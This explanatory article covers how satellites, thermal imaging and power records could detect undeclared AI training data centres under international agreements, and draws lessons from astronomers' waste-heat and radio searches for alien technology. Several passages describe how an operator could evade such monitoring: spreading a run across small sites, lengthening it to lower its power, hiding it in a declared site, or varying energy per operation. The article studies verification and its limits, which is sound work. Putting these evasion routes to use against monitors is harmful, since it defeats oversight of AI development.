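# Detecting covert AI training through waste heat and power draw: what technosignature methods can and cannot do

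## What would a search for hidden AI training look for?

Covert AI training means developing a large AI model without telling the body that monitors such work. It takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat that the building has to remove. Several proposals for international AI agreements therefore include searches from outside, using satellite and infrared images and records of electricity use.

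Astronomers look for alien civilisations in much the same way. They search for technosignatures, which are observable traces of technology such as artificial radio signals, industrial gases or the waste heat that machines give off. Some look for waste heat from computers in particular. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on hypothetical computers that would run on the output of whole stars or black holes, ranks infrared heat as their most robust technosignature, because such a machine must radiate away nearly all the energy it absorbs. *Slysh haloes* (2026) makes a similar case for very cold computers around ordinary stars. But heat is weak evidence of what produced it, and *Project Hephaistos* (2026), a study of stars with unexplained infrared light, describes waste-heat signatures as ambiguous.

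The comparison between the two searches is an analogy that needs testing. No published study seems to have applied the methods of the search for alien technology to data centres. The closest work draws on a different branch of astronomy. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts an algorithm used in gravitational-wave searches, and before that in sonar, to recognise training in the power draw of a site whose location the inspector already knows. The paper tests the method only on simulated power data.

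The two searches share a set of statistical problems. A confounder is an ordinary source that produces the same signal as the target, the thing being searched for. A false alarm is an ordinary site that the search wrongly flags, and the base rate is the share of all candidates that are real targets. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites that draw 10 megawatts (MW) or more around the clock, and one of them is a hidden data centre. A test that never misses, but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sites, would give about ten false alarms along with the one real find. A search that finds nothing can still produce an upper limit, which is the largest amount of the target that could exist without that search detecting it.

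### Training runs, data centres and agreements

An AI model consists largely of numbers, often many billions. In a training run, chips process a batch of data, calculate how each number should change to improve the model's output, make the change and start on the next batch. All the machines need the latest version of the numbers, and they exchange updates so often that developers usually put them in one building, as Parshall (2026) explains in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. The unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

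A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses computers. Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues the largest data centres, counts a site as an AI data centre if it runs specialised AI hardware and its buildings are close together and share a hardware owner or an operator.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to break an agreement that limits AI development. A party could build a forbidden data centre, or it could use a permitted one for a forbidden training run. Proposed ceilings on a single run range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors can put cameras and meters in the sites they know about, but these are of little use if the forbidden run happens in an undeclared data centre, a computing site that nobody has reported to the monitors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) therefore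 treats detecting hidden capacity as the part of the problem on which the rest depends.

Tracking chips may be a better way to find hidden capacity than searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer it in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* because few companies make the chips, so the supply chain is easy to watch, whereas secret data centres may be hard to detect and many small ones can increasingly train a model together. This seems right for chips not yet made, but tracking helps less with those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's records could be traced to an owner, and they expect about a million to stay unaccounted for even after more work. Some kind of physical search would still have to cover those, at least when an agreement begins.

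### From a training run to megawatts

How much heat would a hidden run give off? Take a run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days, on Nvidia's H100, a chip that has become the usual yardstick. (An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100, whatever the actual hardware.)

One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run must perform about 1.16 × 10^19 operations a second. An H100 can in theory perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In real training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and a common assumption is that they reach 40% of that rate, or about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run would therefore need roughly 29,000 chips.

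An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but it sits in a server that also powers processors, memory, fans and power converters. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.28 kW per chip, and Parshall puts the draw in practice at about 1 kW per chip. For 29,000 chips, that is 29 to 37 MW of IT power, the electricity used by the computing equipment itself. Engineers account for cooling and other overheads with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power of the whole facility divided by its IT power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a PUE of 1.2 at peak for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. With the higher server figure and a PUE of 1.2, the total is about 45 MW.

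The example site would therefore draw 30 to 45 MW, the average consumption of some 25,000 to 37,000 American households. The low end leaves almost no power for cooling, and the high end assumes a well-run site. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s with their servers and network draw about 150 MW, which scales to 43 MW here, within the same range. An operator with poor cooling would need more. Parshall, who considers small improvised sites, allows for cooling that adds 30% to 110%, and the top of that range would bring the example to about 60 MW.

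A run of 10^25 FLOP over the same 100 days needs a tenth of the chips and power, or about 2,900 chips and 3 to 4.5 MW. The table shows how the estimates change with the other assumptions.

| Run | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, 100 days | 2,900 | 3–4.5 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP, 100 days | 29,000 | 30–45 MW |
| The same, calculating with 8-bit numbers | 14,500 | 15–22 MW |
| The same, on newer liquid-cooled chips | 29,000 | 19–23 MW |
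| 10^26 FLOP, 4.5 months | 21,000 | 21–32 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP, 740 days | 3,900 | 4–6 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP, 740 days | 39,000 | 39–60 MW |

The 8-bit row may be closer to current practice than the main example. To the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This halves the number of chips needed and the heat they produce. It also explains why Parshall estimates that 10^27 FLOP in 740 days would take only about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW, while the table lists nearly twice as many chips.

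Newer chips do more work per watt. One liquid-cooled Nvidia server from the generation after the H100 is rated at about 0.66 kW per H100-equivalent, roughly half the H100 figure. Among the largest sites in Epoch AI's catalogue, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 works out at about 0.85 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses Amazon's own chips, at about 1.27 kW. An inspector who knows a site's megawatts but not its chips could be wrong about its computing capacity by half, even if the operator made no attempt to mislead.

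A longer run needs fewer chips at once. The total energy stays the same, about 70 to 110 gigawatt-hours in the main example, but the operator spreads it thinner, and a heat signal of 5 MW is a good deal harder to find than one of 40. Against that, the searchers get two years to look instead of three months. There is also a limit to how far it pays to stretch a run, because a competitor who starts later, with better chips and better methods, will at some point overtake it. The formula that Parshall takes from earlier work by Epoch AI is

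T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where T is the longest run worth starting, in years, and the three terms are the yearly growth rates (in logarithms) of hardware performance per dollar, of the efficiency of training methods, and of spending. At today's rates T comes to about 4.5 months. Under a treaty that slowed all three, it would be about two years, which is where the 740 days come from. An agreement that works would thus make slow, low-power runs more attractive to a cheat than they are now.

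These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI finds that companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models, so a secret project that had to do its own research would need more capacity than the table suggests, or more time. The figures are also totals, and the chips need not all be at one site. If an operator divides a run among many small sites, the total heat is the same, but each site emits less of it and is harder to notice.

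The main example, a training run of 10^26 FLOP, is small by current standards. It would use a few per cent of the New Carlisle site's 1,037 MW of IT power, so its heat would not stand out if someone hid it inside a declared site of that size. Searching for heat makes sense for undeclared sites.

### Heat and electricity measure the same thing

A chip calculates by charging and discharging tiny circuits, and each switch turns a little electrical energy into heat. It lifts nothing and stores next to nothing. The fans and pumps stir air and water, and friction soon makes heat of that motion too. A facility that draws 40 MW from the grid hour after hour must therefore shed very nearly 40 MW of heat. (If it burns gas on site to make its own electricity, it sheds more, since the generators have waste heat of their own.)

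A thermal image and an electricity record are therefore two ways to measure a site's power draw. Each can be used to check the other because they can fail separately. Cloud may hide the roof from a satellite while the meter keeps running, and a utility's records may be false while the roof stays warm. When the two agree, an inspector can be more confident of how many megawatts the site draws, but not of what the power is used for, since they would also agree at an aluminium smelter.

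Estimating a site's power draw from its heat requires an extra step, converting temperature to megawatts. A thermal satellite measures land surface temperature, which is the temperature of whatever surface it sees, such as a roof or grass. It averages this temperature over a pixel whose width on the ground is the sensor's spatial resolution. The conversion to megawatts depends on the wind, the building and how the site rejects its heat.

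Can an inspector then run the whole calculation backwards, from megawatts to FLOP? Wasil and colleagues thought that a fairly accurate energy figure should give a reasonable approximation, though perhaps only good enough to catch large violations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, have since worked out how loose the link is when the operator is trying to mislead. They write the power of a machine as

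P = rF + P_0,

where F is the number of operations per second, r the energy that each one costs, and P_0 everything else, such as cooling and idle draw. A meter outside the machine records P alone. The cost r depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls, so very different amounts of computing can produce an identical power trace. From measurements on A100 chips they calculated that, in the worst case, a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could have done in its declared format over the whole period.

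A factor-of-two error in estimating computation is a serious problem for auditing a declared site, where the question may be whether the operator did 1.0 or 1.5 times the permitted work. It is tolerable in a search, where someone who finds an unexplained 40 MW power draw wants to know whether the site could support a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

To detect hidden AI training, an investigator has to find an unknown site, then show that it is a data centre, that it holds AI chips, and that the chips are training a model rather than serving users. A figure in megawatts does not establish that training is taking place. Proposals tend to treat these steps as one. Wasil and colleagues, for instance, suggest energy monitoring to detect both forbidden data centres and forbidden training runs, although the two require quite different evidence.

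Finding an unknown site means searching a whole territory, which researchers who rely on public information rarely do. Epoch AI mostly learns of data centres from news reports, company announcements, databases and social media, then uses satellite images to pin down the location and measure the equipment. Its catalogue covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary sites too small or dull for anyone to have written about, rather than hidden. A search would have to distinguish an undeclared data centre from these sites.

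Once a site has been located, identifying it as a data centre is often the easiest part. According to Epoch AI, external cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. Exceptions include a standard Amazon design that has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

A site's power draw is little help in identifying its chips. Data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, whether they train AI or run ordinary web servers, and so do cryptocurrency mines. Some mines are also very large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mines, with individual sites running up to 500 MW. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a site holds, it infers them from the owner's known purchases. An undeclared site may have no known owner, in which case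 this method cannot be used.

The last task, telling training from use, is difficult even at known sites. The same AI data centre can run experiments, train models and serve users, often for several tenants under secret contracts. Epoch AI notes that media reports suggest most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, and an agreement would have to specify whether those count as training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists classifying workloads separately from inspecting for hidden clusters, and proposes using power measurements to classify them. Total power is not enough, since a site can draw 40 MW whether it is training or serving, but the rhythm of the power draw might be. Training alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, and Kimpson and colleagues set out to detect this pattern with a meter at the facility. Their method assumes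 that someone has already found the site and installed the meter, though Parshall reports that the same rhythm can be detected further upstream in the grid.

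## How do astronomers search for alien technology, and what has misled them?

Astronomers have no example of alien technology to go by, so they look for effects that almost any technology would have, whereas an inspector looking for undeclared data centres knows what a data centre is like. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) collects proposals that range from industrial gases in a planet's atmosphere to probes in our own solar system. The astronomer Jill Tarter coined the word "technosignature" in 2007 to cover all such signs.

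Astronomers have put most of their effort into searching for radio signals. The search for waste heat is just as old, but it needs an infrared space telescope that surveys the whole sky. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, counts only three such missions. Both kinds of search have produced candidates that astronomers took seriously and later traced to ordinary causes.

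### Dyson's argument

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that astronomers search for alien civilisations by their waste heat. He imagined a civilisation expanding into space until its structures caught much of its star's light, an arrangement astronomers now call a Dyson sphere. However its inhabitants used the energy, it would end up as heat, as it does in a data centre. Unless the sphere stores energy for ever or beams it away, it must radiate as much as it absorbs. An observer can therefore measure that heat to find the civilisation's total energy use without guessing what the energy is for.

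Structures around a star would give off heat at longer wavelengths than the starlight they absorb. Their surface would be far larger than the star's, so they could emit the same power at a much lower temperature. At 300 kelvin (K), about 27 °C, thermal radiation peaks near 10 micrometres, in the mid-infrared. A star like the Sun, at about 5,800 K, is brightest in visible light.

Wright, Zackrisson and Lisse (2019) argue in *Technosignatures in the Thermal Infrared* that even a very efficient advanced civilisation would give off waste heat. They say the objection that it would not confuses using less energy per task with producing less heat overall. Computers now need several orders of magnitude less energy per calculation than in the 1960s, but together they use several orders of magnitude more power, all of which ends up as heat. A civilisation could avoid this only by sending energy away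 in an ordered form, such as a powerful radio beam, and thermodynamics limits even that.

Dyson also foresaw the main difficulty. According to Wright, he expected many natural sources of the same signal, especially stars surrounded by dust, and warned that excess infrared light would be weak evidence of alien life until someone found another trace of technology at the same star.

### How bright would the heat be?

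Wright and colleagues give a formula for the change in a star's brightness at infrared wavelengths:

ΔF/F = γ(T*/T_waste)^3 − α

Here F is the light a telescope would receive from the bare star at the chosen wavelength, and ΔF is the change in F caused by the technology. α is the fraction of starlight the technology blocks, and γ is the fraction it re-emits as heat. T* is the star's surface temperature and T_waste is the temperature of the waste heat, both in kelvin. For a civilisation that runs on starlight, γ and α should be about equal.

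The cube comes from combining two effects. Each square metre of a hot surface emits total power in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. To give off a fraction γ of the star's power at the lower temperature, the technology needs a surface that is γ(T*/T_waste)^4 times as large as the star's. At long wavelengths, however, the brightness of each square metre is simply proportional to temperature, so the cool surface is dimmer than the star's by a factor of T_waste/T*. Multiplying the two gives

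γ(T*/T_waste)^4 × (T_waste/T*) = γ(T*/T_waste)^3,

and the −α accounts for the starlight that no longer gets through.

If a civilisation catches 1% of the light of a 5,800 K star and emits it as heat at 300 K, then γ = α = 0.01, the cube of 5,800/300 is about 7,226, and ΔF/F is about 72. The star fades by 1% in visible light, which is easy to miss, but its flux at long infrared wavelengths increases by about 72 times its original value.

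The simple proportionality to temperature holds only at wavelengths well beyond the thermal peak of the waste heat, which for 300 K means far longer than 10 micrometres. The main surveys use wavelengths closer to the peak. Under the full law of thermal radiation, the same 1% would add about 57 times the star's own light at 100 micrometres, 21 times at 22 micrometres and 6 times at 12. Even the smallest of these additions would be easy to measure, provided that nothing else adds infrared light to the same spot.

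### Searching galaxies and setting upper limits

The formula applies to a planet, a star or a galaxy. NASA's WISE satellite mapped the whole sky at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 micrometres, which let astronomers check large numbers of galaxies. In a 2015 search that Wright and colleagues summarise, Griffith and colleagues used the WISE colours of about 100,000 galaxies. They looked for galaxies with far more mid-infrared light than expected from their near-infrared light, most of which comes from stars.

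The search yielded only a first, weak upper limit on γ, mainly because of starburst galaxies. These form stars quickly, and the young stars heat the dust around them. A dusty galaxy and a dust-free one with waste heat can have nearly the same colours in the WISE bands, so WISE data alone cannot distinguish them when each galaxy is measured as a single point.

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, calculated the most waste heat that alien machines could be producing in each of 19,617 nearby galaxies, rather than trying to identify any. They assumed that machines produced all of a galaxy's 12- or 22-micrometre light, plus a margin for measurement error. The upper limit for a typical galaxy was 500 to 900 million times the Sun's output, depending on the assumed temperature. That is 2% to 3% of the starlight of a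 galaxy like the Milky Way.

They used a standard rule to generalize from single galaxies to all galaxies. If a fraction f of galaxies contained the target, the chance of finding none among N would be (1 − f)^N, or roughly e^(−fN), which falls to 5% when fN is about 3. If a search finds nothing in N galaxies, astronomers can therefore be 95% confident that the fraction is below 3/N, or about 1 in 6,500 for 19,617 galaxies.

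The rule is sound, but Huang and colleagues apply it in a way that guarantees zero finds. They count a galaxy towards N only if its infrared light is too faint to contain waste heat above the chosen threshold, so any galaxy that did contain that much would be left out. The limit is therefore fair only where almost every galaxy passes. All 19,617 pass only at thresholds above 48 billion times the Sun's output, which is more than all the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. At a threshold of 21% of that starlight, the paper gives an upper limit of 0.016% of galaxies, but about 5% of the sample, nearly 1,000 galaxies, are bright enough in the infrared to contain that much waste heat. Dust is almost certainly the reason, and the paper names it as the dominant confounder, but these measurements cannot prove it.

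A more cautious method is to count every look-alike as a possible hit. *Project Hephaistos I* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2022) did this for stars in our galaxy. The team calculated how the colours and brightness of ordinary stars would change if Dyson spheres of various sizes and temperatures surrounded them. They then counted the real stars that matched in all four WISE bands and divided by the sample size. Among about 270,000 stars within 326 light-years, fewer than 1 in 50,000, or at most about five, could have a 300 K sphere that catches 90% of the star's light.

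They repeated the count for 290 million stars, a thousand times as many, out to some 16,000 light-years. The limit was forty times weaker, at about 1 star in 1,250, which allows for more than 200,000 spheres. WISE cannot detect many ordinary stars at that distance, and natural infrared sources are harder to exclude. The limits are also weaker for less complete spheres, because more natural objects resemble them.

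### The seven Hephaistos candidates

Project Hephaistos, run mainly from Uppsala University in Sweden, next examined the look-alikes one at a time. In 2024 the group searched about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years. They combined WISE data with visible-light measurements and distances from the European satellite Gaia and near-infrared measurements from the ground-based survey 2MASS. They kept stars that matched the model of a partial Dyson sphere and removed those that seemed young, since young stars often still have dust left over from their formation.

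Seven stars remained, labelled A to G. All are M dwarfs, the small, cool, red stars that make up most of the galaxy's stars. Each was brighter at 12 and 22 micrometres than a bare star should be, as if something at 100 to 275 K were giving off 7% to 17% of the star's output.

The group first considered whether there was dust around the stars themselves. For the third paper of *Project Hephaistos*, published in 2026, they took visible-light spectra of candidates A and D and of three other stars, H, I and J, whose infrared signals had been too weak for the original list. A young star that is still drawing in gas usually shows a strong red emission line of hydrogen. Four of the five had no such line. Candidate I had a weak one, about as strong as that of an ordinary old M dwarf observed for comparison and far below the level that indicates infalling gas. The estimated masses, sizes and surface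 gravities of all ten stars were normal for mature stars.

The remaining explanation was dust from recent collisions between planets or other large bodies. Such debris can be bright enough, but astronomers have found it mostly around larger stars, and the few known cases around M dwarfs show the hydrogen line that the candidates lacked. The candidates would therefore have had to belong to a new class. The stars' own properties offered no clear explanation for the group, and a Dyson sphere was still formally possible.

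The explanation was WISE's limited resolution. Its images blur a point of light to a width of about 6 arcseconds at a wavelength of 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22. (One arcsecond is the width of a small coin seen from 5 kilometres.) Anything that appears this close to a star blends with it, even if it is billions of light-years behind. Some distant galaxies, called hot dust-obscured galaxies, are nearly invisible at short wavelengths because dust hides them, but bright in the mid-infrared because a black hole heats that dust. In WISE images, an M dwarf with one of these galaxies behind it looks like a normal star with waste heat.

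Radio surveys gave the first sign: three of the seven candidates had a radio source close by, though M dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves that a survey could detect. Sharper radio images of candidate G in 2025 showed the active core of a galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star. The infrared light at 12 and 22 micrometres was centred on that galaxy.

Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, then examined old images of the other six candidates, A to F, and of H, I and J. If the star produces all the light, its image should have the same centre at every wavelength. Candidate B's centre at 12 micrometres was 2.7 arcseconds from the star but half an arcsecond from a radio source. Candidate C's was 3.8 arcseconds from the star and 0.4 from a faint object that a catalogue rates as 90%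 likely to be a galaxy. Candidate A had a radio source so close to the star that the images could not separate them. For D, E and F, the evidence of a background source was weak.

They also measured 155 ordinary M dwarfs as a control. The centres of these stars shifted too, enough that about one in three would show an offset as large as C's by chance. The case for C is strong because there is a galaxy at the right spot, not because of the offset itself.

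The James Webb Space Telescope, which takes far sharper infrared images than WISE, observed D and E in July and September 2025. The fourth paper of *Project Hephaistos* reports that the images showed a second object about 1 arcsecond from each star. At 5.6 micrometres, each star supplied about 80% of the light. At 15 micrometres, the star supplied about 2% for D and 10% for E, and the neighbour supplied the rest. Both neighbours' spectral lines were shifted far to the red, which showed that they lie well outside our galaxy. The one behind D is probably a hot dust-obscured galaxy, and the one behind E seems to be a dusty starburst galaxy.

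These images rule out both a Dyson sphere and dust around the star as the source of the excess. To match the temperature and brightness observed, either would have to be no farther from the star than about the Earth's distance from the Sun. From more than 600 light-years away, it would span less than a hundredth of an arcsecond, too little for Webb to distinguish it from the star. However, WISE recorded about three times as much light from E at 22 micrometres as the Webb spectrum contains. The group suspects this is because the two measurements treat extended objects and background light differently, but has not established the cause.

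| Candidate | Distance (light-years) | Fitted temperature | Share of starlight | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 466 | 138 K | 8% | Probably a background galaxy, from a radio source |
| B | 690 | 275 K | 7% | Strong evidence of a background galaxy |
| C | 716 | 187 K | 14% | Strong evidence of a background galaxy |
| D | 690 | 178 K | 16% | Background galaxy, seen by Webb |
| E | 896 | 180 K | 8% | Background galaxy, seen by Webb |
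| F | 864 | 176 K | 17% | No contaminant found so far |
| G | 815 | 100 K | 13% | Background galaxy, seen in radio images |

Candidate F is still unexplained, but that is poor evidence for a Dyson sphere. D and E had the same "weak" rating as F based on archival data, and Webb observations then showed a galaxy behind each of them.

### Why the group underestimated the risk

The 2024 search team did consider background galaxies, but estimated that they would affect only a few candidates. The fourth paper of *Project Hephaistos* explains what went wrong. The team used the number of suitable galaxies in the sky to calculate the chance that one lies within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star, which was about 12 in a million. They multiplied this by the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres, which gave two or three cases.

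But some of those stars were among the 200,000 only because a galaxy behind them had supplied the infrared light. Without it, WISE would not have detected them at those wavelengths at all. The calculation should have started from all 5 million stars, and then the expected number is about 60. (The same mechanism may have affected the control stars that Ren and colleagues used. They too had to be detectable at both wavelengths, a condition that more than 99% of M dwarfs failed.)

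Sixty is itself too high, because many of the galaxies would show up in visible light and other steps of the search would remove them. A proper estimate would count only galaxies that are bright in the mid-infrared and almost invisible otherwise. Explaining all seven candidates would require at least one such galaxy for every two square degrees of sky. Surveys of hot dust-obscured galaxies have found fewer than a tenth as many, but they counted only brighter ones, and fainter galaxies are usually much more common. Such galaxies could plausibly account for all seven candidates, though nobody has yet shown that they do.

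Selecting the seven strangest objects out of 5 million made the problem worse, because it will collect rare coincidences, including ones that nobody would expect for any particular star.

### Telling dust from waste heat

Wright and colleagues describe three kinds of further observation that can distinguish dust from machines, and what each should show. The first is a spectrum, which splits the infrared light into its wavelengths. Cosmic dust contains soot-like carbon molecules that glow at particular wavelengths, including 6.2, 7.7 and 11.3 micrometres, and silicate grains that cause a dip near 10 micrometres. Warm machinery would give a smoother spectrum. Webb's spectrum of the object behind E showed strong carbon features, while its spectrum of the object behind D showed weak ones and a silicate dip.

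Sharper images help because they show where the heat comes from. Dust in a galaxy is clumpy and collects where new stars form. Waste heat from a civilisation that had spread among the stars should follow the stars, so it should also appear between the spiral arms and throughout old elliptical galaxies, where there is little dust. Around a single star, an image can show that the heat comes from a disk or, as with D and E, from a different object.

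The third test looks for far-infrared light, at wavelengths of roughly 100 micrometres and more. Dust usually has a range of temperatures, and the cold dust shines at these wavelengths. Waste heat at a few hundred kelvin would be bright in the mid-infrared and comparatively faint beyond it. This test is hard to apply to the Hephaistos candidates because all of them are far too faint for existing all-sky far-infrared surveys, and the ALMA telescope array in Chile could detect only four of the ten, at wavelengths near 1 millimetre.

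A star's age also helps astronomers judge an infrared excess. Planet-forming systems lose their dust over time, so debris disks are common around stars 10 million to 1 billion years old but almost unknown around stars several billion years old. An old star with a strong infrared excess is therefore a better candidate than a young one, although the M dwarfs show that the excess can still come from another object.

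All these tests need a good telescope pointed at one object for some time, so astronomers can apply them only to a short list. They cannot repeat the whole survey at higher resolution until at least the 2030s, when proposed space telescopes might cover large areas in more detail. The Hephaistos group suggests checking early in the search whether a star's image shifts between wavelengths. This should remove many false candidates, but the group reports that the check showed no sign of a problem with candidate D and only a marginal one with E.

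The search is still worthwhile. Astronomers in the field credit Dyson with the rule that a search for aliens should yield interesting results even if it finds no aliens. This one has found dusty galaxies fainter than those specialists usually study, each with a star near it in the sky that could help a ground-based telescope correct for atmospheric blur.

### Pointing on and off the target

In radio searches, natural look-alikes are less of a problem. No known natural source emits a signal only a few hertz wide, so a signal that narrow comes from technology. It is harder to show that the technology is not human, because phones, satellites, aircraft beacons and other human radio sources are so common.

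Astronomers' standard method for identifying interference from the ground is to point the telescope at the target, then away from it, then back, several times. A signal from a transmitter near the target star should appear only in the "on" observations. Interference should also appear in the "off" observations, because it enters from the side wherever the telescope is pointed. A dish can be 100,000 times less sensitive to the side than straight ahead, but a local transmitter is so much closer than a star that its signal can still overwhelm the target's.

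Astronomers also check how a signal's frequency changes over time. A transmitter on a planet that rotates and orbits its star accelerates towards or away from the Earth, so its frequency drifts, by the same Doppler effect that changes the pitch of a passing siren. A signal with no drift probably comes from something fixed to the ground near the telescope.

Smith, Price and colleagues (2021) applied both tests to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, in *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest*. They belong to Breakthrough Listen, a ten-year search for signs of intelligent life. In April and May 2019 the Parkes radio telescope in Australia observed the star for 26 hours, between 0.7 and 4 gigahertz. The software found 4,172,702 narrow signals, three quarters of them with no drift. Only 5,160 appeared in several "on" observations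 and in none of the "off" ones between them. The team then inspected plots of these and rejected all but one, because they were faintly visible in an "off" observation, resembled known interference or matched a registered transmitter.

They also set an upper limit on any steady, narrow signal from Proxima Centauri in that frequency range, which must have been weaker than the faintest one they could detect. Multiplying the flux of that faintest signal by 4πd², the area of a sphere whose radius d is the distance to the star, gives a maximum power of 1.9 gigawatts for a transmitter that radiates equally in all directions. A beam aimed at the Earth could produce the same signal with much less power. The limit doesn't apply to other frequencies or to a transmitter that was off that week.

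### The signal BLC1

Astronomers named the surviving signal BLC1, for "Breakthrough Listen candidate 1". It was less than 4 hertz wide, at about 982 megahertz. Its frequency drifted smoothly, and the drift rate changed slowly, as it would for a transmitter on a rotating or orbiting body. The signal appeared intermittently over about five hours, longer than a passing satellite or aircraft would stay in view, and none of the "off" observations clearly contained it. No registered transmitter within 1,000 kilometres used that frequency.

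*Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (Sheikh, Smith and colleagues, 2021) begins with the on-off test, which was weaker than usual. Because the observations were designed to watch the star for flares, the telescope spent 30 minutes on the star for every 5 minutes off it. The reference objects were also bright radio sources that added noise. Together, these made any signal about three times harder to see in the "off" observations. The team calculated that BLC1 should still have been detectable there, but they did not find it even after adding up all nine "off" observations. Either the signal came from one part of the sky, or it happened to fade whenever the telescope turned away.

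Next they tested whether motion could explain the drift. Cars and aircraft fast enough to cause it would have left range too soon, and slower ones would have caused too little drift. The drift of signals from satellites in high orbits changes too quickly. Several space probes were above the horizon that day, but neither their positions nor their drifts matched the signal. The drift did not match a transmitter at rest relative to Proxima Centauri either, though one on a planet there could have produced a drift of the right size.

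The team looked again on three days in November 2020 and five days in spring 2021, using the same equipment and schedule at the same local time, but did not detect BLC1 again. *A Search for Optical Laser Emission from Proxima Centauri*, a 2021 study of visible light from the star, included 29 spectra from the months around the detection, and none showed laser light. These results made an alien transmitter less likely but could not rule one out, since it could have been switched off.

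A search for look-alikes settled the question. Sheikh and colleagues found dozens of signals with the same kind of drift at other frequencies and on other days, and these were clearly interference. Their frequencies were related to those of common clock oscillators, the components that set the pace of digital electronics. An oscillator's frequency shifts slightly as it warms up or its voltage changes, so its signal can drift even when nothing is moving. When signals from several devices meet in an imperfect electronic component, they mix and create new signals at sums and differences of the original frequencies. BLC1 matched the look-alikes and was a mixture of local human signals whose strength happened to vary in step with where the telescope was pointing.

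Such a coincidence is unlikely for any one signal, but the software had found more than 4 million signals, so there were many chances for it to happen. Smith and colleagues point out that alien transmitters must be rare if they exist at all, so a signal that survives every filter is still most likely to be unusual human interference. The laser study recommends observing with at least two telescopes a kilometre or more apart, so that a source close to one of them cannot be mistaken for a distant one.

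## Can a thermal satellite see a data centre at work?

Dyson could treat infrared light as a measure of total energy use because a structure in space can lose heat only as radiation. A data centre loses nearly all of its heat to moving air and evaporating water, so a thermal satellite detects only the warmth of the surfaces that the heat passes on its way out. Whether those surfaces show up in an image depends mostly on the cooling equipment and the satellite's pixel size.

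### From the chip to the air

A metal plate on top of each chip transfers the chip's heat to air that fans blow across the plate or to liquid that pumps push through it. In most large sites, a water loop then carries the heat to equipment outside the server rooms.

An air-cooled chiller uses refrigeration to draw heat out of the water and releases it through a condenser, a set of hot finned coils with fans that blow outside air over them. A dry cooler has coils and fans but no refrigeration, so it works only while the outside air is cooler than the water. In a cooling tower, warm water trickles down through a stream of air, part of it evaporates, and the rest flows back cooler. Many sites combine these methods. A 2026 investigation by the Uruguayan news outlet Amenaza Roboto, published by the Pulitzer Center, describes a data centre in Pando that belongs to the state telecoms company Antel.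 Chillers with condensers on the roof provide most of the cooling there, and large rotating heat exchangers take over some of it when the weather is cool enough.

Air leaves a data centre's condensers 8 to 14 °C warmer than it went in, according to Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). With a rise of 11 °C, each cubic metre carries off about 13 kilojoules, so a 40 MW site has to move about 3,000 cubic metres of air a second, more than the volume of an Olympic swimming pool.

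To measure where this air goes, the Arizona researchers also drove cars with fast temperature sensors around four data centres near Phoenix between June and October 2025. The smallest drew 36 MW and the largest 169 MW. Air downwind of the sites was on average 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than air upwind, and at most about 2 °C warmer. The difference was detectable up to 500 metres away. A thermometer on a nearby street downwind can therefore detect the heat of a large data centre, but detecting it from a satellite is harder.

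### Warm surfaces, warm air and evaporation

Thermal satellites must observe the ground at wavelengths where the atmosphere is nearly transparent, roughly 3.5 to 5 and 8 to 13 micrometres. A gas that does not absorb at a given wavelength does not emit at it either, so the warm exhaust from a data centre is almost as invisible to the camera as the cold air around it. The camera records the coils, fan housings and pipes, and any roof or ground that the exhaust has warmed.

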